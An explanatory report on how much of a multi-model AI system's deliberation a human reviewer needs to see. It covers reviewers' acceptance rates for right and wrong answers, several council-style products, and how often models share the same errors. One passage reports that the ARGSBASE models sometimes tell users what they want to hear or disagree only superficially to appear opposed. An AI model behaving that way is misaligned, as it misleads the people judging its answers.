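# How much of a multi-model AI system's reasoning a person needs to see to judge its answer

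## What the reviewer has to decide, and how to tell whether a display helps

In multi-model deliberation, several AI models answer the same question and compare, criticise or debate their answers before anyone receives a result. One model, the synthesiser, combines these into a single answer or summary. A person, the reviewer, then has to accept that answer, reject it or send it back. The models may have produced many pages of argument by then, and the system's designer has to choose how much of it the reviewer sees.

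### What a run leaves behind

Suppose a clinic wants to know which of two vaccine refrigerators will cost less over ten years. One costs €4,000 and uses 2 kilowatt-hours a day. The other costs €4,900 and uses 1. Models A and C, working separately, assume that electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and pick the €4,000 refrigerator. Model B assumes 30 cents and picks the €4,900 one. The models then read and criticise one another's answers. B objects that 20 cents is an old tariff. C looks up the clinic's current contract, finds a price of 30 cents and changes its answer. A keeps its original answer. The synthesiser writes that the €4,900 refrigerator saves about €195.

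| What the run leaves behind | In this case |
| --- | --- |
| First answers | Two for the cheaper refrigerator, one for the dearer, each with a calculation |
| Critiques | B's objection to the 20-cent tariff |
| Changes of mind | C switches, A does not |
| Evidence checks | The contract, with its price of 30 cents |
| Votes | Two to one for the dearer refrigerator |
| Final text | "The dearer refrigerator saves about €195" |

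Each model may also have written a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. A reviewer could be shown any of this material, whole or in summary. The final text is right, but a reviewer who sees only that cannot tell how much the answer depends on the tariff. Below about 25 cents, the cheaper refrigerator is the better choice.

Some working systems produce only some of the items in the table. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which three models answer without reading each other's work. An analyst model writes notes on their claims, conflicts, calculations and named sources, and a writer model composes the final answer from only the question and those notes. A run therefore has no critiques, votes or revised answers to show. If a caveat in one of the three answers is missing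 from the final answer, though, a reviewer can use the notes to find out whether the analyst or the writer dropped it. The notes contain no evidence checks because the models had no search tool, so the listed sources are ones that the models named but nobody opened.

Other designs leave a fuller record. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), four models diagnose a case and rank one another's anonymised answers, which yields something like a vote, before a chair model writes the result. In *pAI/MSc* (2026), a system for machine-learning research, three models criticise each other's drafts over several rounds, and the synthesiser has to give reasons for choosing between them. A reviewer can easily see whether a model changed its answer only if the designers ask every model twice. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*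 (2026), each model answers alone, joins a group chat of up to ten rounds, and then answers again.

### Everything, or only the answer

The case for showing everything is that an error can enter at any stage. The models may share a false assumption, a good objection may go unanswered, or the synthesiser may drop a caveat. A reviewer who has only the final text can find such an error only by redoing the work. A summary of the discussion helps only partly at best, because a model usually writes it too and it can be wrong.

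The obvious argument against showing the reviewer everything is length. The system in *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) keeps every model's proposal and its notes on the other proposals from each round, and cuts each text off at 4,000 characters. With three models and three rounds, that could come to 72,000 characters, or roughly 12,000 words, for one question. Few people will read that much carefully before approving a purchase such as a refrigerator. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people check the work of a web-browsing agent and found that logs detailed enough to expose errors were overwhelming, while summaries of the process could hide errors.

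Decision theory also offers an argument for showing only the answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, consider a perfectly rational person who has all the facts of a case and the AI's recommendation. An explanation derived from these adds no information, so it cannot change what such a person does. Real reviewers overlook things, and an explanation may help them notice what they missed, but it may also lead them into a mistake. The argument does not apply to an evidence check that brings in a new fact, as the clinic's contract did.

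Reviewers' preferences are not enough to show which display helps them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected ratings such as trust and confidence alongside behaviour. They conclude that these ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on an AI when they should. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, participants, who were mostly nurses, gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings but still accepted half of them. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment in which people preferred simple explanations to displays that forced them to think, and trusted them more, although those displays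 did more to stop them from following wrong advice.

People can become more confident while their judgement gets worse. The OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), a machine-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents, summarises a study in which flawed AI answers cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and more than doubled confidence. By contrast, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the display people rated best also gave the best results on questions from a law-school admission test, though the researchers could know this only because they had measured the results as well as the ratings.

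### Two acceptance rates

To tell whether a display helps, an experimenter needs to count reviewers' decisions. The experimenter shows reviewers a set of answers already known to be right or wrong and records two rates. The right acceptance rate, H, is the share of correct answers that reviewers accept. The wrong acceptance rate, F, is the share of incorrect answers that they accept. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report the same two rates as "correct judgment" and "misjudgment" in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

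Discrimination is H minus F. A reviewer who accepts everything has H = 1 and F = 1, so discrimination is zero. A reviewer who rejects everything or tosses a coin also scores zero. A perfect reviewer, with H = 1 and F = 0, scores 1.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a much less reliable guide. If reviewers have H = 0.80 and F = 0.25 with a plain display, and H = 0.95 and F = 0.40 with a richer one, discrimination is 0.55 either way. The richer display has only made them accept both right and wrong answers more often, by 15 percentage points. Yet if 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the number of correct decisions rises from 795 to 915, which looks like a large improvement in judgement. If only 500 are right, the number is 775 with either display.

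Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found something very close to this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Between the plainest and the richest display, H rose from 67.8% to 77.4% and F from 56.2% to 64.6%. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but discrimination rose only from 11.6 to 12.8 points.

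H − F has a weakness of its own. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell two kinds of case apart) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they act). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to the checking of AI-assisted work. In terms of acceptance rates, sensitivity is

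d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. H = 0.95 and F = 0.40 give a d′ of about 1.9. A stricter reviewer with exactly the same sensitivity could have H = 0.83 and F = 0.17, and then H − F would be 0.66 instead of 0.55. A modest change in H − F may therefore come from a shift in strictness alone, and it is safer to look at both rates as well as the difference. On the other hand, d′ becomes infinite whenever an observed rate is 0 or 1, which happens easily in a test with few errors, unless the analyst applies a correction. The plain difference has no such trouble.

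Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction in terms of payoff. Their "reliance loss" is what a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, and their "discrimination loss" is what the person loses by following it in the wrong cases. Someone can accept the right number of answers and still do badly by accepting the wrong ones.

### Overreliance and its opposite

Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, so F measures it directly. Automation bias is the tendency to prefer an automated recommendation to one's own judgement, even when better, contradictory information is available. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, but that putting more effort into verification helps. In one of those studies, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 82.3%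 to 45.5% when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

People also reject a lot of good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They were generally reluctant to change their minds, and only 14 percentage points more likely to do so when the AI was right. Berger and colleagues got better results from a procedure without advice, in which a human and the AI decide independently and a second human breaks the tie if they differ. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average, but required the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

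Explanations have so far done little to close the gap. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of research on explainable AI, finds that they add only a small gain over the AI's advice alone, and that studies with a higher risk of bias report larger gains. The averages may be too pessimistic for people who review answers every day, since reviewers who hear about their past mistakes may improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that only 10 of the 74 studies it re-examined had conditions where participants learned how their decisions had turned out.

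### When review is worth doing

Even a reviewer with respectable discrimination can do more harm than good. Let p be the share of the system's answers that are right. Without review, every wrong answer goes through. With review, the gain is the wrong answers that the reviewer catches, a share (1 − p)(1 − F) of the total, and the loss is the right answers that the reviewer rejects, a share p(1 − H). Review beats accepting everything when

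(1 − p)(1 − F) × cost of a wrong answer accepted > p(1 − H) × cost of a right answer rejected

Of 1,000 answers with p = 0.9, H = 0.95 and F = 0.40, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The reviewer accepts 855 of the right answers and rejects 45, and accepts 40 of the wrong answers and rejects 60. Review does more good than harm here if accepting a wrong answer is more than three quarters (45/60) as harmful as rejecting a right one. The share of errors among accepted answers falls from 10% to about 4.5%, but more than 40% of the rejected answers are right.

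The harm done by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one depends on what happens next. If a rejected answer goes back to the models for another run, rejecting a right one wastes some minutes and computing time. If rejection means that a patient waits a week for treatment, it may do great harm. Participants in the used-car experiment had only two options, so rejecting a right verdict meant giving a wrong one. Averaged over all displays, they overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. They would have done better to accept everything, unless accepting a wrong answer did more than about 2.1 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

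The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which counts as one unit of harm. In the example of 1,000 answers, review then prevents a net 60 × 5 − 45 = 255 units. It is therefore worthwhile only if the time spent reading the display is worth less than about a quarter of a unit per answer. A display that takes twice as long to read must raise H or lower F enough to justify the extra time.

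A display that makes reviewers accept more answers, without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones, can still be an improvement if they have been rejecting too many right answers from a good system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the ideal strictness: with p = 0.9 and both kinds of mistake equally bad, a reviewer should reject an answer only on evidence at least nine times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, that factor falls to one. How readily reviewers should accept answers therefore depends on the system and the stakes, but getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones is useful at any stakes.

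Review is harder to justify when the models are more accurate. At p = 0.99, a reviewer with the same H and F catches 6 wrong answers in 1,000 and rejects about 50 right ones, so accepting a wrong answer has to do more than eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one for review to be worthwhile. Romeo and Conti report that people often stop examining the output of a system they believe to be highly reliable, so F would probably rise too. If it rose to 0.80, the reviewer would catch only 2 of the 10 wrong answers, and accepting a wrong answer would have to do about 25 times as much harm.

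## What existing products show and leave out

Microsoft's Critique feature is meant to make answers more accurate before anyone reviews them. Of five systems released since late 2025, it shows the reviewer the least.

### One finished report

Critique is part of Researcher, the agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files and writes long reports with citations. A Microsoft employee, gauravanand (2026), announced it on 30 March in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*. One model plans the research, searches repeatedly and writes a draft. A second model checks that the sources are reputable, that the report covers the whole request and that every key claim has a precise citation. It then writes an improved version, which goes to the user. Microsoft (2026) names GPT as the drafter and Claude as the reviewer in its product roadmap.

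Microsoft's announcement, roadmap and notice to administrators do not mention any way for the user to see the draft, Claude's objections or the edits. In the clinic's case, GPT might draft a report recommending the cheaper refrigerator, and Claude might correct the electricity price and reverse the recommendation. The user would learn of the correction only if the final report happened to mention it. If Claude had replaced a correct price with a wrong one, the user would have no way to notice that either.

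Microsoft does show edits in Excel. Since about the start of November 2026, Copilot's replies there have linked to the sheets, tables and ranges it changed, so that people can review the edits while they read the reply (Microsoft, 2026). The equivalent for Critique would be a list of the claims that Claude added, removed or altered.

Users may not know that a second model took part. According to the March announcement, Critique runs by default when the user leaves the choice of model on "Auto". But according to Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), revised in April, it runs when the user picks "Critique" from the menu. Only customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, can use the feature. When Microsoft last updated the roadmap entry, on 4 August, Critique was still in development, with general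 release planned for December 2026.

Since November, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for delegated office work, has been able to split a Frontier customer's request among several models and merge their work into a single document (Microsoft, 2026). For example, it can research all of a company's competitors in parallel. Each model does its own part of the task, so this is not multi-model deliberation and there is no disagreement to show.

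### What the benchmark result measures

Microsoft supports its claims for Critique with a score on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks that Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search service, adapted from its users' requests. As *DRACO* (2026) explains, experts helped to write an average of about 39 criteria for each task. A model then reads a report and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Criteria have weights, which are negative for faults such as unsupported claims. The score is

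100 × (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

and a negative result counts as zero. If a task's positive weights add up to 200, a report that earns 120 of them but also incurs a penalty of 25 scores 47.5.

Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points (standard error 1.9) higher than Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the DRACO paper. Microsoft used GPT-5.2 as the judge, which had given Perplexity's system 50.4, so Researcher with Critique scored about 57.4. Absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. Gemini 3 Pro gave Perplexity's system 70.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 75.5, though all three judges ranked it first among the systems in the paper.

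The 7.0 points compare Microsoft's product with another company's, so they don't measure the effect of adding a second model. Microsoft also compared Critique with Researcher running on a single model, and gauravanand reports gains of 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. If Microsoft scored each of these out of 100, as the DRACO paper does, the second model added only about 3 points overall, and Researcher was already ahead of Perplexity without it. The gain was not statistically significant for academic questions or for searches for a single obscure fact, two of the ten subject areas.

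These figures measure the quality of reports, not whether users catch errors in them. The judge has a list of about 39 things to look for, but a user of Critique has only the report. Critique may well raise the share of answers that are right (p), but Microsoft has published nothing about how many right answers (H) and wrong answers (F) users accept. In its notice to administrators, Microsoft promises reports that are "more reliable and easier to trust", but greater trust on its own would lead users to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

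The DRACO results also give a reason not to judge a report by how well it reads. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the best system scored 90.3 for presentation but only 67.9 for factual accuracy. Almost nine in ten criteria describe something a good report should contain, so a system can lose many points through omissions. Readers will find those hard to notice without another report to compare.

### Complete answers under a summary

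Model Council, Perplexity's product for comparing models, sends a user's question to three models at once, for example Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, according to the technology news site CIOL. A separate synthesiser resolves conflicts between the three responses where it can and writes a single answer that shows where the models agree and differ. Users can also open each model's full response, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. Perplexity launched the feature on 5 February 2026, on the web only, for Max subscribers. Both accounts describe the launch version, and Perplexity may have changed it since.

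The user sees far more here than with Critique, but the synthesiser still selects which conflicts to mention. For the refrigerator question, its output might note that the responses give different electricity prices. It might also treat the conflict as resolved in favour of 30 cents and leave it out. A user could discover this by opening all three responses, but would have little reason to if the synthesis flagged nothing.

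Microsoft's Council shows the full answers from the start. When the user selects "Model Council" in Researcher, a GPT model and a Claude model each research the question and write a complete report. A judge model then reads both and writes what Microsoft calls a cover letter, which covers where the reports agree, where they differ (in the size of a number, say, or how they interpret a fact) and what each contributes that the other lacks. Listing these unique contributions could help a user spot omissions. Council does not merge the reports. On its help page, Microsoft suggests that users choose one or combine the two, so the user has to put together the final answer and may have to reject both reports.

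Reading both reports could take a long time. In the DRACO tests, Claude Opus 4.6 with web search produced an average of about 8,100 output tokens per task, or roughly 6,000 words. If most of that was the report, two such reports would take about 50 minutes to read. Many users will probably start with the cover letter and open the reports only where it mentions a difference. The judge model then has much the same power as Perplexity's synthesiser, because users are unlikely to look for a difference that the cover letter omits.

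Neither product has the models respond to one another. If Council's two reports used different electricity prices, the user could learn this from the cover letter but would have to look up the contract themselves, because neither model would go back and do it. This may be a good use of the user's time, since the cover letter would have narrowed two long reports down to one number. When the models agree, users get no similar indication of what to check, and both companies present agreement as grounds for confidence, although models can share a mistake.

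Microsoft (2026) postponed Council's general release from July to December 2026 in the August update of its roadmap. Until the release, customers need to be in the Frontier programme to use it.

### Every answer and every review

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, released LLM Council in November 2025. It is a small program that people download and run on their own computers. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes his description of it as a web app that looks much like ChatGPT but sends each question to several models. VentureBeat sets out the stages:

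1. Four models answer separately. The default set was GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.
2. Each model receives the others' answers without their names, and ranks them for accuracy and insight.
3. A chairman model, Gemini 3 by default, receives the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes the final answer.

The user can open every first answer and every review in its own tab. With four models, that makes eight texts besides the final answer. The tabs are particularly useful because the default chairman is one of the four models that answered. A user who suspects the chairman favoured its own answer can compare that answer with the final one and see how the other models ranked it.

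When Karpathy used the program to read book chapters, the models consistently praised GPT-5.1 most and Claude least in their reviews, but he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. This is one person's taste, and it doesn't show whether he would have caught a factual error. But a user who sees the rankings can notice that the models' preferences differ from their own. If the program showed only the chairman's answer, those preferences could shape the text without the user noticing.

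The models do not answer again after the reviews, so the tabs contain objections but no replies. In the refrigerator case, a user could read model B's objection that 20 cents is an old tariff but would not find out whether A or C accepted it. No stage of the program checks the contract.

Karpathy announced at the start that he would not support the program and suggested that users ask a language model to change it however they like, so there is no official later version to compare with the original. VentureBeat points out that the program keeps no log of who asked what. An organisation would need such a log to check later what its reviewers could see.

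### The discussion as it happens

The research interface *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) displays the most, because the user takes part in the discussion. The user talks with two models, Command R and Llama 3.3, while a third model moderates and makes sure that the user speaks at least once every three turns. Every message stays on the screen with the name of the model that wrote it. A fourth model, DeepSeek R1, does not speak but updates a side panel that shows a summary, points of agreement, open questions and a map of the arguments.

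A reviewer with a long discussion to read could use such a panel as an index, but the instructions that Turkstra and colleagues published for it have some gaps. The fourth model has to list points of agreement and unresolved questions, but it isn't asked to say who disagrees with whom. For the map, it has to give each claim with its supporting premises, but the instructions don't mention objections. A claim that another participant has refuted could therefore appear in the map with only the reasons in its favour, and the reviewer would have to scroll back through the conversation to find the refutation.

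Some of the disagreements shown may not be genuine, either. Turkstra and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes seem to tell users what they want to hear, and at other times seem to disagree superficially to appear opposed. Unlike the other systems, ARGSBASE aims to help people think a question through and does not produce a final answer for them to accept or reject.

| System | First answers visible | Critiques visible | Disagreement visible | Who writes the summary |
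| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critique (Microsoft) | No view of the draft documented | None documented | None documented | Claude writes the final report |
| Model Council (Perplexity) | Yes, if the user opens them | No critique stage | Marked in the answer | A separate synthesiser |
| Council (Microsoft) | Yes, two full reports | No critique stage | Described in the cover letter | A judge model |
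| LLM Council (Karpathy) | Yes, in tabs | Yes, in tabs | Yes, by comparing the tabs | The chairman, by default Gemini 3 |
| ARGSBASE (Groningen) | Yes, in the conversation | Yes, in the conversation | In the conversation, and partly as open questions | DeepSeek R1 |

### Tests with users

No user test of Critique, Perplexity's Model Council, Microsoft's Council or LLM Council appears to have been published, but Turkstra and colleagues asked 12 people to try ARGSBASE and fill in a questionnaire. All 12 found it easy to use and agreed that it helped them consider several perspectives, and 11 wanted to use something like it again. One complained that the models' replies matched the user's own views too closely. Participants chose their own topics, and the suggested topics included whether students should be allowed to use ChatGPT for schoolwork. Such questions have no agreed right answer, so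 the study could not measure how many right or wrong answers people accept. Turkstra and colleagues call for a more rigorous evaluation, including a comparison with single-model tools.

*Perspectra* (2025) describes a similar interface, a forum in which users can call on particular AI experts, follow separate threads and see the arguments on a map. Eighteen people wrote research proposals with it and with an ordinary group chat, and the study recorded what they did as well as what they thought of the forum. With the forum, they showed more frequent and deeper critical thinking and revised their proposals more often. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but people can revise a proposal often without fixing its worst mistake.

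A simple experiment could test Critique's display. Participants would judge reports that a second model had revised, some of them now correct and others with an error that the revision had introduced or missed. Half the participants would see only the finished report, and the other half would also see a list of the changes. If the list helped, the second group would accept fewer of the wrong reports without rejecting many more of the correct ones.

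## Several answers side by side: what agreement and dissent do to judgement

Council products let a user see whether several models agree. An experiment at the University of Tokyo comes closest to testing how this affects people's decisions. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and asked each to make 50 predictions on one of three subjects: whether a person in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

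Participants first read a short profile and gave an answer. Then one, three or five AI advisers each gave an answer and a written explanation, one after another, and participants could change their minds. Every adviser was right in 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

### One, three or five advisers

People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three subjects. On income, they were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On dating, the medians were 68% with three and 64% with one. On reoffending, the number of advisers made no significant difference, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any subject. These results come from 260 participants. The other 88 had three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone, which did not significantly change the participants'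 accuracy.

Tsuchiya and Baba also looked at cases where a participant's first answer differed from that of most advisers. When the majority was right, they counted how often the participant switched to its answer, and called this relative positive AI reliance. When the participant was right, they counted how often the participant kept their answer, and called this relative positive self-reliance. Among people who start out disagreeing with the advice, the first measure is the right acceptance rate, H, and one minus the second is the wrong acceptance rate, F.

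On income, people with three advisers switched to the majority's correct answer in 90% of cases when the advisers were unanimous and in 46% when one dissented. They kept their own correct answer in 21% of cases against a unanimous panel and in 60% against a split one. The table converts the averages for all three subjects into H and F.

| Subject | Vote | Switched to a right majority (H) | Switched to a wrong majority (F) | H − F, in points |
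| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 3–0 | 90% | 79% | 11 |
| Income | 2–1 | 46% | 40% | 6 |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 54% | 58% | −4 |
| Reoffending | 2–1 | 31% | 25% | 6 |
| Dating | 3–0 | 59% | 68% | −9 |
| Dating | 2–1 | 37% | 35% | 2 |

These rates varied a lot from person to person, so the small differences in the last column mean little. The large changes are in the two columns before it. A dissenting adviser made people much less willing to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend highlighting minority views because they reduce overreliance. Minority views did reduce overreliance in this experiment, but they also reduced the acceptance of right answers by about as much.

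When one of five advisers dissented, people switched to the majority's answer less often than when all five agreed, both on reoffending (38% of the time instead of 67%) and on dating (42% instead of 65%). They still became more accurate after a 4–1 vote on all three subjects. After a 3–2 vote their accuracy did not improve, and on income their confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information.

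Each adviser was a decision tree, a set of simple rules learned from past cases, rather than a language model. GPT-4o turned the three features that most influenced the tree's prediction into an explanation. The advisers could not read one another's answers, object to them or change their own. In the clinic's case, model B dissented because 20 cents was an old tariff, and C then checked the contract. Such an exchange could not happen here, so the experiment is evidence about votes with separate reasons attached, but not about what people do when a dissenter has found a mistake. Participants also had to pass a check on each explanation before they could go on, whereas a busy reviewer may look only at the count of votes.

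### How much dissent to expect

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that good advisers will often disagree even when nothing is wrong, though people may read a split vote as a sign of a problem. Condorcet's 1785 theorem says that if advisers are independent and each is right more than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority more reliable. Sasahara and colleagues point out that adding advisers also makes disagreement more likely.

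Suppose that n independent advisers answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability q. They all agree if all are right, which has probability qⁿ, or if all are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that a user sees at least one dissenter is therefore

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

Three advisers who are each right 80% of the time disagree in 1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³ = 48% of cases, even though their majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. With nine such advisers, the majority is right 98% of the time, but at least one adviser dissents 87% of the time.

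A reviewer who rejected every split answer from the panel of three would reject about four right answers for every wrong one. In 100 questions, the panel would split on about 48, with the majority right on about 38 and wrong on about 10.

The probability of visible dissent and the probability of a right majority both approach 1 as the panel grows, at rates that depend on q, the accuracy of each adviser. The chance that everyone agrees shrinks roughly like qⁿ, and the chance that the majority is wrong shrinks roughly like (2√(q(1 − q)))ⁿ. These rates are equal at q = 0.8, because 2√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8. If advisers are at least that accurate, a right majority is more likely than visible dissent in a panel of any size. If they are less accurate, dissent becomes more likely once the panel is large enough. With advisers who are right 70% of the time, a panel of five has an 83% chance of dissent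 and an 84% chance of a right majority, while a panel of seven has a 92% chance of dissent and an 87% chance of a right majority.

Sasahara and colleagues mostly use a stricter definition of dissent, which requires at least two advisers on each side. A panel of three can't meet it, and at 70% accuracy it delays the crossing until there are 14 advisers, but the boundary stays at 0.8. The boundary isn't a point at which reviewers' judgement suddenly gets worse. A divided panel can still be right, and nobody has yet tested whether people behave differently on either side of the boundary.

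The size of the majority is more useful to a reviewer than the mere fact of dissent. In this model, the odds that the majority is right are

(q ÷ (1 − q)) to the power of the margin

where the margin is the number of votes for the majority's answer minus the number against. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, a 3–0 vote and a 4–1 vote are both right 93% of the time. A 2–1 vote and a 3–2 vote are right only 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. A 3–2 vote in the Tokyo experiment may therefore have had little to teach people in the first place. That cannot be the whole explanation, though, since people did become more accurate after 2–1 votes, which should have been no more informative.

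A vote count can also help people who are poor at judging individual answers, because answers with a wider margin are right more often. Suppose three independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, answer 1,000 questions. On average, 343 answers will be unanimous and right, 27 unanimous and wrong, 441 split with a right majority, and 189 split with a wrong one. If reviewers accept these at the rates in the table for income, they accept 65% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones overall. Discrimination is therefore 20 points, although it is only 11 points among unanimous answers and 6 among split ones. The improvement comes entirely from reviewers trusting unanimous answers more.

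### When models make the same mistakes

Unanimity is a strong sign of a right answer in that example only because the advisers are independent. Of the 370 unanimous answers, 343 are right, or 93%. If the three advisers always made the same mistakes, they would agree on everything, and a unanimous answer would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser's. The votes would then add no information, and discrimination would fall back to 11 points.

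Real models are somewhere in between. Researchers often use a correlation to measure how much two models share errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same questions. To illustrate a correlation of 0.4, suppose that all three advisers give the same answer on 40% of questions, as if two had copied from the third, and answer independently on the rest. Unanimous answers are then right only 78% of the time.

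Several groups have measured correlations of about that size. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences: does the second follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as n correlated ones gives

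n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. The majority of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. People disagree about many of these sentences, so the error rates may look worse than they would on questions of fact.

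Newer models share errors on questions of fact too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems with a single correct answer. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as Chen had predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. On those problems, neither a vote among the models nor a display of their answers could have given a person the right answer.

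Models that are wrong on the same question often choose the same wrong answer, so a reviewer sees agreement rather than conflicting answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

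Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In a pool of 15 models, Chen found a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using simple classifiers trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

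Gorbett and colleagues explain this with an equation. If both models accept false claims at the same rate e, the rate at which they both accept the same one is

e² + correlation × e(1 − e)

If two models are each wrong on 25% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 13.0% of questions. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers that figure to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 20% lowers it to 9.8%. A system's designer may therefore do better by choosing more accurate models than by choosing more varied ones.

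Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the questions are harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each of many medical questions, apparently from a single model. Between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong on three standard tests, compared with 79% on a fourth test written for experts. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on difficult cases from real patients, and a majority chose the same wrong option on 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases. Six systems recommended the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. No system's response expressed uncertainty about a case it got wrong.

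Dissent can still be useful despite these results. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So on about one question in seven, a reviewer shown all 15 answers would have seen the right one even though the vote was wrong. The reviewer would still have needed a way to recognise it, such as looking up the statute.

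Agreement is even harder to interpret for questions without a single right answer. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) ran 16 models on 15 such cases and estimated that their answers varied as much as those of 1.7 independent contributors, compared with 1.4 for one model asked the same question repeatedly. Sixteen votes for one course of action would therefore have given a reviewer little more variety of opinion than repeated answers from one model.

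### Agreement read as confirmation

People seem to give weight to agreement even when it is no sign that an answer is right. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues tested this. GPT-5.1 judged each car's price three times: from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. Participants had to accept or reject the third judgement as advice. The researchers made agreement uninformative by selecting cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the first two judgements agreed.

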